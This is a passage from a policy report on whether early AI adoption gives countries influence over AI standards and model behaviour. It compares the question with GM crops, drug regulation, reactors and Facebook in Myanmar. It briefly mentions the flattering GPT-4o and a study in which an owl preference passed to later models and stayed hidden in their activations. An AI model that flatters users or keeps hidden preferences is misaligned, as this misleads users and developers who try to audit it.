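On this account, a country could use very little AI and still do well if its national body was organised and its companies paid experts to attend. More recent data fit this reasonably well. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) compares leadership posts at ISO and the IEC with patents and scientific papers. Germany, France and Britain hold more posts than their research output would suggest, while the United States and China hold fewer.

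### Who runs the AI committee?

SC 42 had 49 participating countries in September 2025, along with 26 observers and more than 800 experts. Each participating country has one vote, so Ireland, with about 0.2% of the world's AI users, has about 2% of the votes.

The committee's chair and manager both come from the United States. ISO lists Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027. Most of the work happens in working groups, some of them shared with other committees, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 names the people who convene them. The table shows those posts alongside Microsoft's estimates of national AI use.

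| Country | AI use, first quarter of 2026 | Convenor posts, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 0 |
| Ireland | 48.4% | 3 |
| France | 47.8% | 1 |
| Spain | 44.2% | 0 |
| Netherlands | 42.1% | 0 |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 0 |
| United States | 31.3% | 2 |
| Germany | 31.1% | 0 |
| Japan | 22.5% | 2 |
| India | 17.6% | 0 |
| China | 16.4% | 1 |

Britain holds two of the other six posts, and Italy, South Africa, Switzerland and Australia hold one each. Across the eleven countries in the table, the rank correlation between AI use and convenor posts is −0.02, which is effectively zero. Eleven countries and fifteen posts are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but there is no strong one in this group.

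Ireland has both heavy AI use and influence over AI standards, but the influence came first. David Filip, who sits on the committee for Ireland, led its early study of trustworthy AI, and Dublin hosted its third full meeting, both years before ChatGPT existed. Ireland's national body, NSAI, also deliberately places people in such roles. Its *ICTSCC Annual Report 2024* describes NSAI's experts as committee leaders, project editors and liaisons with the European Commission. This fits Büthe and Mattli's explanation much better than one based on how many Irish people use chatbots.

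Convenors are supposed to run meetings impartially, so these posts are an imperfect measure of influence. Editors, who prepare the drafts, may matter more. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), among the appointments the committee renewed in October 2020, British editors had four projects, French and German editors two each, Chinese, Indian and Japanese editors one each, and American editors none. The list is old and omits newer projects, but it suggests that having an American chair does not mean that Americans draft the standards.

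An expert's nationality also does not always show whose interests they represent. The United States Studies Centre points out that one American company with offices in London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney could pay for experts on several national delegations. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies, so counting posts by country could attribute some of those companies' influence to Ireland.

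### China's growing part

China has tried harder than any other country to gain influence in these bodies. Its leadership posts across all ISO committees rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, according to the United States Studies Centre. Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* explains that the state is closely involved, with a government agency representing the country at ISO and the IEC. More than 400 people attended a meeting of China's national counterpart to SC 42 in December 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). SC 42's own full meetings draw about 250 people.

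These numbers have not given China control. In 2023 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84% of ISO's leadership posts. A study for the US government, based on what American companies reported, found that China's effective influence at ISO and the IEC had grown only slightly.

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is more of a worry for China's rivals. Chinese companies made 4% of the contributions to its telecoms standards in 2002 and 55% in 2021, though some participants complained that many of the proposals were poor.

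China also provides the best argument for a link between adoption and standards. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a Chinese strategy of developing technology and proving it at home, then using that success to shape world standards in favour of Chinese companies. The government wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration of the economy by 2027. The strategy could well work for factory robots and wireless networks, where China makes the equipment and other countries want to buy it. Rhodium adds that it depends on access to foreign markets. Japan's i-mode shows that technology that succeeds at home can have little influence on world standards if it isn't exported.

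### Europe's late standards

Europe is attempting something like GSM for AI, backed by a law. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN-CENELEC, which brings together the standards bodies of 34 European countries, to write standards for the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". Regulators then assume the company meets the matching part of the law. This gives the people who draft the standard considerable power over what the law means in practice.

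They have struggled to finish the standards, which were due in August 2025. In April 2025, Euronews reported that the work would run into 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the two organisations adopted "exceptional measures" that October, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The new target was the last quarter of 2026. Adam Leon Smith, a British expert who works on AI standards, described heated disputes among the hundreds of people involved over working methods and who could take part. He also saw a conflict between meeting the law's deadline and reaching a sound, broad agreement.

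GSM took nine years too, but Europeans could wait for digital phones because hardly anyone had one. Frontier models are already in use, and developers replace them within months. The European standards also mainly concern high-risk uses such as hiring, while the Code of Practice covers the models themselves. The standards could change how a company tests a recruitment tool built on Claude, but they probably wouldn't change Claude's general behaviour.

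### Protocols that began inside companies

De facto standards for AI agents have moved much faster than formal ones. Agents need an agreed way to connect to a calendar, a database or a shop. Anthropic built one for its own staff, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and released it for anyone to use in November 2024. A year later, programmers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that connect a model to a particular tool, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all supported the protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). More than 60,000 software projects adopted OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a standard file of instructions for coding agents, within about four months of its release. By comparison, SC 42 took over three years to get ISO/IEC 42001 from an approved plan to publication.

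In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave both to the new foundation, which belongs to the non-profit Linux Foundation. All eight of its top-tier members were American companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its board chair, David Nalley, works for Amazon. European companies such as SAP and Ericsson joined at the second tier. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), it had 305 members by October 2026, and China's Ant Group had also joined at the second tier.

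The US government is willing to let companies lead on standards. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) offers voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols, and research on security and how agents prove their identity. It also aims to maintain American leadership in the international committees, and explicitly refers to "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

MCP clearly became a standard because programmers and rival AI companies used it. American companies wrote the protocol, although the United States ranks only 21st in the share of its people who use AI. A German engineer who builds an MCP server helps the protocol spread and can suggest changes to it, because the work is open. Asking a chatbot for recipes gives people no similar way to influence the protocol, even if ten thousand of them do it.

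MCP mostly governs how messages travel between a model and its tools, but it also addresses some behaviour. Its 2025 specification instructed companies to get a user's consent before an agent used a tool, but stated that the protocol could not enforce this. Each developer still decides how often its agent asks for consent.

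## What earlier technologies show: crops, medicines, reactors and social media

South Korea profited from adopting its mobile standard early because its companies also built the phones. But the political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that using a technology widely can matter more than making or inventing it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy fastest tends to overtake its rivals, even if others invented it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving and are put to use in most parts of an economy.

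Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries and pulled ahead. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, while American companies used computers more widely. Ding credits these successes largely to education and training that produced many ordinary engineers.

Ding's theory concerns economic power. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate his book with him in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, and he replies that he wants to explain differences in productivity among great powers. Nobody in the debate suggests that Americans' heavy use of machines let them decide how other countries' machines should work. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen come closest to this report's question when they ask whether dependence on foreign platforms and standards could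 hold a country back.

Under Ding's theory, slow adopters could lose influence indirectly, because a country that grows more slowly becomes a less important market. But the effect would be gradual. If early adoption added one percentage point a year to a country's growth, its economy would be about 22% larger after 20 years than without it. A country with 2% of the world market for AI might then have 2.4%. Daniel Drezner also points out that the gains from a general-purpose technology can take decades to appear.

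### Flax, wheat and soybeans

Genetically modified crops carry genes that scientists have added or altered, often so that the plant survives a weedkiller. American farmers adopted them quickly from 1996, but in the late 1990s the European Commission stopped approving new ones. It also barred imports of unapproved modified crops and of any shipment containing a trace of them. This was hard on exporters because grain from thousands of farms travels through the same silos and ships. *Busy Bees, Zero Tolerance, Foregone Trade and Inhibited Investment* (Kerr and Hobbs, 2012) describes how the ban affected what farmers in other countries grew.

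Canada had approved a genetically modified flax called Triffid, but about 70% of Canada's flax exports went to the EU, and the seed's owners withdrew it before farmers grew it commercially. In 2009 a new test found traces of Triffid in European baked goods, and the EU stopped importing Canadian flax until exporters set up a testing scheme. Kerr and Hobbs cite an estimate of more than $110 million in losses that year. European manufacturers, who had no other source of flax for linoleum and paint, bore the largest share.

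Wheat was a much bigger opportunity for Monsanto, an American seed company that had been working since 1997 on a spring wheat that could survive its Roundup weedkiller. Wisner (2003), in *Market Risks of Genetically Modified Wheat*, a report published by a farm campaign group, warned that if farmers grew Monsanto's wheat, the United States could lose 30–50% of its hard red spring wheat exports and the price might fall by about a third.

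Wisner's figures show why farmers might refuse a crop that yields more. Exports made up about 40% of demand for spring wheat, so losing 30–50% of them would remove 12–20% of all demand. People don't eat much more bread when wheat is cheap, so farmers would have to sell the surplus as animal feed. Monsanto's wheat raised yields by 5–15%. Even with a 15% larger harvest, a farmer who got a third less per bushel would lose 23% of their income (1.15 × 0.67 = 0.77). A neighbour who had refused the seed would lose a third, because foreign buyers couldn't be sure which wheat was modified.

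On 10 May 2004 Monsanto suspended its plans for the wheat. According to the Mail & Guardian, it did so under pressure from American and Canadian farmers who feared losing their markets in Europe and Japan. Monsanto (2004) did not mention Europe or Japan. It blamed a fall of nearly 25% since 1997 in the area planted with spring wheat and a lack of agreement in the industry, though worry about exports was a large part of that disagreement.

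*Rejecting New Technology* (Berwald, Carter and Gruère, 2006) offers a different explanation. Monsanto had promised American growers that it would release the wheat in the United States and Canada together or not at all, so Canada's strict rules on new wheat varieties acted as a veto. These explanations are compatible, so cautious importers were probably one cause among several.

In 2008 the American wheat industry adopted a rule that it would support a genetically modified wheat only after every major export market with a working system for approving such crops had approved it, according to U.S. Wheat Associates' *Wheat Industry Principles for Biotechnology Commercialization*. A major market was one that took at least 5% of American wheat exports. A country's say therefore depended on how much American wheat it bought, not on whether its own farmers used the technology. The large foreign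 customer imagined earlier, which provides 3.3% of Anthropic's revenue, would fall below such a threshold.

American farmers still grow no genetically modified wheat commercially, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Wheat Sector at a Glance*. *Argentina First in the World to Approve Drought Tolerant HB4® Wheat* reports that Argentina approved the HB4 variety in 2020 but made sales conditional on import approval from Brazil. Brazil gave that approval the next year. Even so, Argentine farmers were growing only about 120,000 acres of it, according to *Wheat* by CBAN, a Canadian group that campaigns against modified crops.

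Soybeans turned out very differently. The EU imports about 33 million tonnes of soybeans and soy products a year, according to the Ukrainian Grain Association. Its main suppliers were early adopters of modified crops, according to FEFAC's *Facts and figures relative to the import of GM products*. By 2025 farmers worldwide were growing 216 million hectares of modified crops, of which soybeans made up 49% (Japan's agriculture ministry, *世界の遺伝子組換え農作物栽培状況（2025年）*). The EU still approves imports of new modified soybeans that its own farmers have little prospect of growing. *BASF’s Nemasphere trait highlights Europe’s biotech divide despite EU import approval* (Morrison, 2026) describes one such approval from November.

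Europeans were wary of both modified wheat and modified soybeans, so two differences between the crops probably explain why the wheat failed and the soybeans spread. The first is that people eat wheat directly, whereas most soy is fed to animals or made into oil, so much of it escaped the labels that put shoppers off. The second is that Europe could buy unmodified wheat from several other countries, but would have struggled to feed its livestock without soy from the Americas. In the bargaining model, Europe's loss from refusing a supplier, *L*, was low for wheat and high for soy.

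Cautious importing countries can still delay a crop's launch after they stop trying to keep it out. CAST (2024), an American association of agricultural scientists, says that seed companies delay launching new crops because countries approve them at different times. Legal pressure did little to speed up European approvals. The United States and Canada won a case against the EU's import ban at the World Trade Organization in 2006, but the EU did not approve its first product under its new system until 2010.

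A country that avoids AI would struggle to gain this kind of leverage. Europe and Japan had it because they already bought ordinary wheat from America and could stop. A country that has never used ChatGPT has no existing trade with OpenAI to cut off, though it may buy many other products from Google and Microsoft. Even the wheat importers could only keep modified wheat off the market, and had no say in which genes Monsanto worked on.

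### Slow approval, influential rules

Medicines are the best example of a cautious country setting terms for others. *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* explains that a 1938 law required American companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. In the early 1960s an FDA officer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide. Thousands of children were born with severe defects in Europe and Australia, where companies sold the drug. Congress tightened the law in 1962.

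Companies now had to prove in properly controlled trials that a drug worked. They also had to send the FDA a plan before testing a drug on people, and to test it in phases, starting with a few volunteers to check safety and ending with large trials in patients.

New medicines then reached Americans late. Of 180 new drugs introduced in Britain and the United States in the decade from 1962, only 21 were at first available only in the United States, according to Time's *Medicine*. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester who thought the rules were too strict, later extended the comparison to 1979. In the nine areas of medicine he studied, three to four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States (Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*). Drugs introduced in both countries usually reached Britain first.

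Meanwhile, other countries adopted rules like America's. Healthcare Economist's *How the FDA has influenced pharmaceutical regulation in other nations* (2019) lists when they introduced phased trials, using dates from a book by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. The European Economic Community did so in 1975, West Germany in 1978, Australia in 1989–90 and China in 1999. It dates Britain's to 1963, the same year as the United States. Both countries were responding to thalidomide, so Britain may not have been copying anyone.

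In *Reputation and Power* (Princeton University Press), Carpenter attributes the FDA's power to its reputation. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, he distinguished its power to keep a drug off the market from its power to shape the methods and vocabulary of medicine. Companies might drop a promising drug halfway through testing because they expected a refusal, and nobody outside would hear of it. Thalidomide also made the agency's slowness look wise. Carpenter considers Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug the most vivid event in building the agency's reputation, according to Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010).

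But companies around the world probably wouldn't have followed American rules because of reputation alone. The United States was the largest market for medicines, so most companies wanted to sell there. Once they had paid for trials that satisfied the FDA, they could submit the same results to other regulators. American companies also developed many of the world's drugs. The United States had advantages in market size, expertise and domestic suppliers, so this case can't show which mattered most.

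Norway was also cautious about new drugs, but its market was small. For decades it approved a new drug only if it met a medical need that existing drugs did not, which kept the number on sale unusually low. Few countries copied that rule, and Norway dropped it in 1994 when it joined the European Economic Area. A small country that is strict about AI may resemble Norway more than the United States of 1962.

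Drug companies also make some changes for one country and others for every country. They sell the same molecule everywhere, but each country's regulator decides which illnesses they may sell it for. Wardell complained that the FDA approved narrower uses than its counterparts elsewhere, but those limits applied only in America. A trial requirement, however, affects patients everywhere because it helps determine which molecules make it through development.

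Something similar could happen with AI if a large market required a test before release and developers trained their models to pass. But the AI Act does not require a regulator's approval before a developer sells a general-purpose model. A test as slow as a drug trial would also often finish after the developer had replaced the model. And people agree more easily on whether a patient has recovered than on what counts as a good answer about a disputed territory such as Kashmir.

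### Does a country have to sell reactors?

American officials and nuclear companies often say a country that stops building and exporting reactors loses its influence over nuclear safety and the spread of nuclear weapons. They have a good reason to think so, because a reactor can run for 60 years or more, and its owner may need fuel, parts and advice from the supplier for much of that time. The supplier can attach conditions to all of these.

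The United States attaches many conditions to reactor exports. Before American companies can export a reactor, the buyer's government must sign an agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Since 1978 the law has generally required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept international inspection of all their nuclear sites. They also need American consent to reprocess fuel, which separates out plutonium that they could use in a bomb.

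Competition between suppliers can weaken such conditions. In 1975 Brazil wanted technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing fuel, which the United States wouldn't sell. West Germany agreed to provide both as part of a deal for up to eight reactors. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues that the spread of nuclear weapons depends partly on whether the great powers compete for nuclear customers or cooperate to restrict supply. If so, American influence would decline as other countries took over the market.

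Of the 52 reactors on which construction had begun since 2017, 25 were Chinese designs and 23 were Russian, according to an early 2025 count by the International Energy Agency. China builds mostly at home, while Russia dominates exports, with about 20 reactors under construction in countries such as Turkey, Egypt and Bangladesh, and often supplies the loans and fuel. Russia has used its position to limit some risks. For instance, a 2005 agreement requires Iran to return the used fuel from its Russian-built reactor at Bushehr.

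Yet the United States obtained one of its strictest nuclear cooperation agreements after it had almost stopped building reactors. In that 2009 agreement, known as a section 123 agreement, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory. That December it hired a South Korean company to build its four reactors, but the project still needed American permission because the Korean design used American technology. The first head of the Emirati nuclear regulator was an American, a former senior official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

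The Emirates also wanted to reassure the world about their intentions and stay close to Washington, so exports may still matter. But the agreement shows that old patents, experienced regulators and an alliance can preserve a country's influence for decades after its reactor construction slows. The alliance may matter most. In 1976 South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant after the United States threatened the financing for a reactor and the two countries' security ties.

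Countries with no reactors to sell have sometimes influenced nuclear safety. Before admitting Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria, the EU made them promise to close eight Soviet-designed reactors, and all eight have shut. Austria, which built a nuclear plant but voted in 1978 not to open it, used the Czech Republic's application to press for safety improvements at the Temelín plant near its border. The applicants badly wanted membership, and it is hard to think of anything of similar value that a cautious country could offer Anthropic or OpenAI.

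Austria had less success in 2008, when the United States asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to allow nuclear trade with India, which had nuclear weapons and had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group decides by consensus, so Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, none of which used nuclear power, could each have blocked the deal. They held out through one meeting and most of a second. They gave way after India restated its voluntary promise not to test weapons and the United States put more pressure on them than they could withstand.

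Exporting more nuclear technology may not make the world safer, even if it increases the exporter's influence. Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries that received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes. But Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power had seldom gone on to acquire weapons, partly because their programmes drew attention and exposed them to sanctions.

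AI has no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and a ministry can leave its chatbot supplier much sooner than the owner of a half-built reactor can leave the reactor's supplier. But the Emirati case resembles the dispute over Claude Mythos in that American jurisdiction reached foreign customers through technology that American companies created.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Myanmar adopted social media about as fast as any country could. In the early 2010s, a SIM card could cost hundreds of dollars. Two foreign phone companies arrived in 2014 and sold SIM cards for about $1.50, and many people joined Facebook as soon as they bought a phone. The country had around 2 million Facebook users in 2014 and about 20 million in 2018, out of some 53 million people. Many of them used little else online.

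Facebook was unprepared in Myanmar. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for the company could speak Burmese. Much of the country also used a non-standard encoding for Burmese letters, which Facebook's software had trouble reading.

The danger was clear by July 2014, when a false accusation that Muslim men had committed rape spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died. According to Wired, officials asked a consultant with American contacts to reach Facebook, but he could not get hold of anyone. The government then blocked the site, and Facebook's staff got in touch to ask why it was down.

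In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Soldiers and nationalists had spent years spreading hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook. United Nations investigators later called the company's response slow and ineffective. Facebook removed the accounts of the army's commander and other military figures in August 2018. In November 2018 it admitted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence.

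Local organisations in Myanmar had been warning Facebook for years. Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook's systems had detected a wave of dangerous messages there in September 2017. In April 2018 six of the organisations wrote to him that they had reported the messages themselves, after the messages had already spread widely. Facebook had many users in Myanmar and detailed feedback from some of them, but did too little in response.

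Germany had far more effect on Facebook's conduct. In 2017 it passed a law that let the authorities fine large social networks up to €50 million if they failed to deal properly with complaints about illegal posts. Facebook had about 1,200 people reviewing posts at its German centres by early 2018, compared with about 60 for Myanmar that June. That was 20 times as many reviewers for one and a half times as many users. Some of the reviewers in Germany handled other languages, so the real gap was smaller, but it was probably still large.

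Besides its law, Germany had users who were worth much more to advertisers than Myanmar's. In the last quarter of 2018, Facebook's revenue per user was $34.86 in the United States and Canada, $10.98 in Europe and $2.96 in Asia and the Pacific. At the Asian average, 20 million users in Myanmar would have brought in $59 million that quarter, about 0.35% of the company's revenue, and the true figure was surely lower. Fast adoption had brought Myanmar many users but little market power, and its government lacked the staff and laws to make up for that.

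Events in Myanmar contributed to a change in Facebook's global policy. In July 2018, after bloodshed in countries such as Myanmar and Sri Lanka, the company announced that it would remove false information that could lead to physical violence. Heavy use of Facebook in Myanmar may have mattered, since misuse of a little-used site would have done less harm and drawn less attention. But Myanmar gained this influence through a catastrophe that foreign journalists and the United Nations had brought to the world's attention.

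More state power over Facebook might not have helped the people most at risk. The army that attacked the Rohingya was part of the state, and a government able to influence Facebook in 2017 might have used that power to silence critics of the attacks. The army blocked Facebook within days of seizing full power in February 2021, and Facebook banned the army later that month.

A chatbot's private answer does not reach a crowd as a viral Facebook post does, but it is also harder for outsiders to notice. Current models handle Burmese much better than Facebook's software did, so a developer can serve Myanmar reasonably well without employing many Burmese speakers. The developer still needs a reason to check how well its model works there.

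### How well the comparisons fit

These technologies differ from AI in how fast they change, how easily companies can offer different versions in different countries, and how many suppliers there are.

| Technology | How fast the product changes | Can companies vary it by country? | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified crops | A new trait takes more than ten years to develop | With difficulty, because grain mixes in transport | A few large seed companies |
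| Medicines | A molecule stays the same for as long as it is on sale | Approved uses, but rarely the molecule | Dozens of large companies |
| Reactors | One design can run for 60 years | Yes, since each sale has its own contract | A handful of exporting countries |
| Social media | Companies adjust it constantly | Yes, through local rules and reviewers | A few large companies |
| Frontier AI | New models arrive every few months | Instructions and filters easily, weights at a cost | A few companies, mostly in two countries |

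Cautious countries had the most influence over crops and medicines, which change slowly and are hard to keep separate for each country. Monsanto could not supply modified wheat to Americans and guarantee that none would reach Japan. AI is more like social media, which changes faster and is easier to vary by country. This suggests that developers will often respond to a country's demand by changing their systems only there. But AI-generated text crosses borders as grain does, which may be why Anthropic's watermark is worldwide.

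Four hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule. People remember Monsanto's wheat, thalidomide and the violence against the Rohingya because something dramatic happened. They are less likely to write about a cautious country that asked for changes and didn't get them, or about heavy users whose habits gradually reshaped a product. Other cases, such as emoji in telephony, might have made adoption look more important.

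Systematic studies of technology adoption exist, but they measure things other than influence. As Drezner and colleagues note, Ding supplements his historical cases with a statistical comparison across countries, which tests whether better training in software skills goes with wider use of computers. In a 2010 paper, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and estimated that differences in these delays accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income between countries.

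None of this shows who decided how the technologies worked. No study appears to have compared early and late adopters across many technologies to see which got designs or rules changed for everyone. Researchers could get adoption dates from data like Comin and Hobijn's, but they would also need to know each country's share of sales, whether it had its own suppliers, and which changes it sought, including those it failed to get. The failed attempts would be the hardest to find, because companies and governments seldom publish them.

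## Whether influence lost early can be regained

If using AI early gives a country influence over how AI behaves, the disadvantage of starting late depends on how long that influence lasts. In the tutor example, Chile starts using AI five years before Austria. Austria will soon have as much influence as Chile if developers revise their models so often that little of Chile's early influence survives. But if early decisions last, Austria may live for decades with choices it had no part in.

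If half of any influence survives each year, a quarter is left after two years and about 0.1% after ten. If 95% survives, about 90% is left after two years and 60% after ten.

Austria also builds up influence of its own once it starts. Suppose both countries gain the same amount for each year of use, and a share *r* of it survives each year. After Austria has used AI for *n* years, its influence as a share of Chile's is

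(1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*ⁿ⁺⁵)

| Years since Austria started | If half survives each year | If 95% survives each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 32% |
| 5 | 97% | 56% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 75% |

Nobody has measured the real rate, and it probably differs between a rule about tone and a rule about weapons.

### Which rules last

OpenAI has reasons to keep old rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Model Spec to a constitution with case law, and points out that publishing the rules constrains change because the company has to make any change openly. Other developers can also copy a rule that Chile helped to shape, because OpenAI put the text in the public domain, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

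But OpenAI revises the Spec often, and usually aims to describe behaviour no more than three months ahead of its current models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October 2026 rewrite dropped most of the Spec's style rules. Mowshowitz found that it also removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and that users could now override a rule about controlling side effects. He still judged the new Spec "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one, with much the same order of authority.

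The rewrite suggests that influence over tone can disappear within a year or two, while influence over the highest-ranking rules lasts longer. A country that had persuaded OpenAI to add a rule making ChatGPT more curious would have lost that rule in October, but if it had helped write the limits on localization, those would still be in place.

A model's behaviour can also change without a change in the rules. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored how consistently models handle matched requests from opposite political sides. GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.2 43.0%, and GPT-5.5 57.2%. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two releases of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped accommodating liberal users' views but still accommodated conservatives'. The auditors couldn't tell from outside whether xAI had intended this. A government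 that persuaded a developer to make its model treat Kashmir even-handedly would have to check every new release.

### What new models inherit from old ones

Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so an early preference could survive after the model that first had it is gone. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how long a preference lasts when each model is trained on the previous one's output. They trained three copies of a small open model to favour owls, then had each copy continue sequences of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They repeated this for ten generations.

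At first the models mentioned owls every time they were asked to choose an animal. After one generation they did so 55.6% of the time, and after ten generations 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls. Most of the loss came in the first step, and the share of the preference that survived each generation then rose from about 86% to 93%. If only 55.6% had survived every step, 0.3% would have remained after ten generations.

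When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standard instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity still showed traces of a preference for them. A developer could therefore wrongly believe it had removed an early bias.

This result is narrow. Every generation started from the same original model, nobody trained against the preference, and the researchers chose two of the three chains because more of their answers passed the filter. In a fourth chain, few answers passed and the preference did not carry over. A real developer would also train each new model on the developer's current specification. But the experiment shows that replacing a model doesn't necessarily remove what the old model learned.

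A larger study, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), offers some support to both sides. It compared 106 models' answers to survey questions with those of about 95,000 people. In the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, each model's answers became less varied over the generations, which suggests that developers are settling on a narrower set of values. Yet successive releases in the same family also differed from one another. A country that starts late may well see the models' values change again, though perhaps not in the direction it wants.

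### Habits and official contacts

Users can preserve old behaviour by complaining when a company removes it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. The complaints kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, until OpenAI removed it in February 2026. Habits may last longer with agents that hold a person's files, contacts and past conversations, because these are harder to move to a rival.

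Relationships between governments and developers probably last longer than the way a chatbot behaves. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models, and Britain's AI Security Institute has already tested the company's safeguards. Officials with such access can object before a model is released. A country that starts in 2031 would first have to train testers and win the developer's trust.

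Countries that adopt AI late can still form relationships with its developers. OpenAI's work with Estonia led to similar partnerships with other countries, and ENISA eventually got Mythos 5. Latecomers may have less to offer, though, if Forethought is right that middle powers' leverage will shrink as the American lead grows.

### Could AI make early choices permanent?

Some writers on the long-term future think advanced AI could let values survive almost unchanged for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) uses "lock-in" for a point after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Values are locked in when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller range than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

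Governments have usually changed because of invasion, rebellion, the deaths of leaders or new technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove or weaken each of these causes. An institution could store its values in AI minds able to judge new cases, and keep copies in many places so that no local disaster could destroy them all. Before a major decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original mind to check whether its current systems had drifted from those values. Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise rebel. They think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer if most leading powers backed it and gave it the means to defend itself.

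In the decay example, this would mean a yearly survival rate extremely close to 100%. For a third of early influence to last a million years, the yearly loss could be only about a millionth of what remained.

They argue that this is feasible but say much less about how likely it is. It would also require developers to work out how to give an AI stable, intended goals. MacAskill, in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, estimates that the variance in how good or bad the future could be will fall by about a third this century. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists the mechanisms he has in mind, including AI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power, but he isn't very confident that they will come about. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens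 in roughly a billion years, though that would be too late to help Austria.

The possibility of lock-in makes any delay more serious, because a country that was absent at the decisive moment could never catch up. But influence at that moment would depend on power over the most advanced systems, which is only weakly connected to a country's use of chatbots in 2026. A late country could also ask for a more flexible arrangement. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

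### What waiting buys

A country that waits can avoid harms that others discover first. Countries where few people used ChatGPT in April 2025, for example, had little exposure to the flattering version of GPT-4o. Late users may also get a better product, as Japanese speakers did when OpenAI's models improved in their language. And a ministry that has not yet signed a long contract can choose among more options, including open models that did not exist when others bought. But while it waits, a country misses any benefits of earlier adoption, as Americans missed useful medicines while the FDA was slow to approve them.

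The evidence on whether late adopters learn from others is mixed. Singapore came late to building models, though not to using them, and its state-backed SEA-LION programme adapted open models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) recommends the programme as an example for Europe, because Singapore gained skill in training models without trying to compete at the frontier. In Myanmar, by contrast, most Facebook users joined ten years or more after the site opened, but neither the government nor the company used those years to prepare.

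Waiting therefore helps most when officials use the time to watch and prepare, and Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, doubts that most middle powers do. His main evidence is the response to the Biden administration's rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. The rule put India in the second tier and split the EU between tiers, yet Leicht saw no meaningful public reaction. He thinks only the United Arab Emirates, which negotiated a chip deal after the Trump administration took office, understood what was at stake.

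This is somewhat unfair to the EU, since two European commissioners publicly objected to the chip rule when the US announced it. Leicht's broader warning is harder to dismiss. He expects no "wake-up call", because a country that falls behind a little each month never has a month bad enough to force a change of policy. He adds that visits from AI executives have made many European policymakers more sceptical, since they suspect a sales pitch. A government that underestimates the pace of progress may not realise that waiting two years means missing several generations of models.

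### Slow use and slow development

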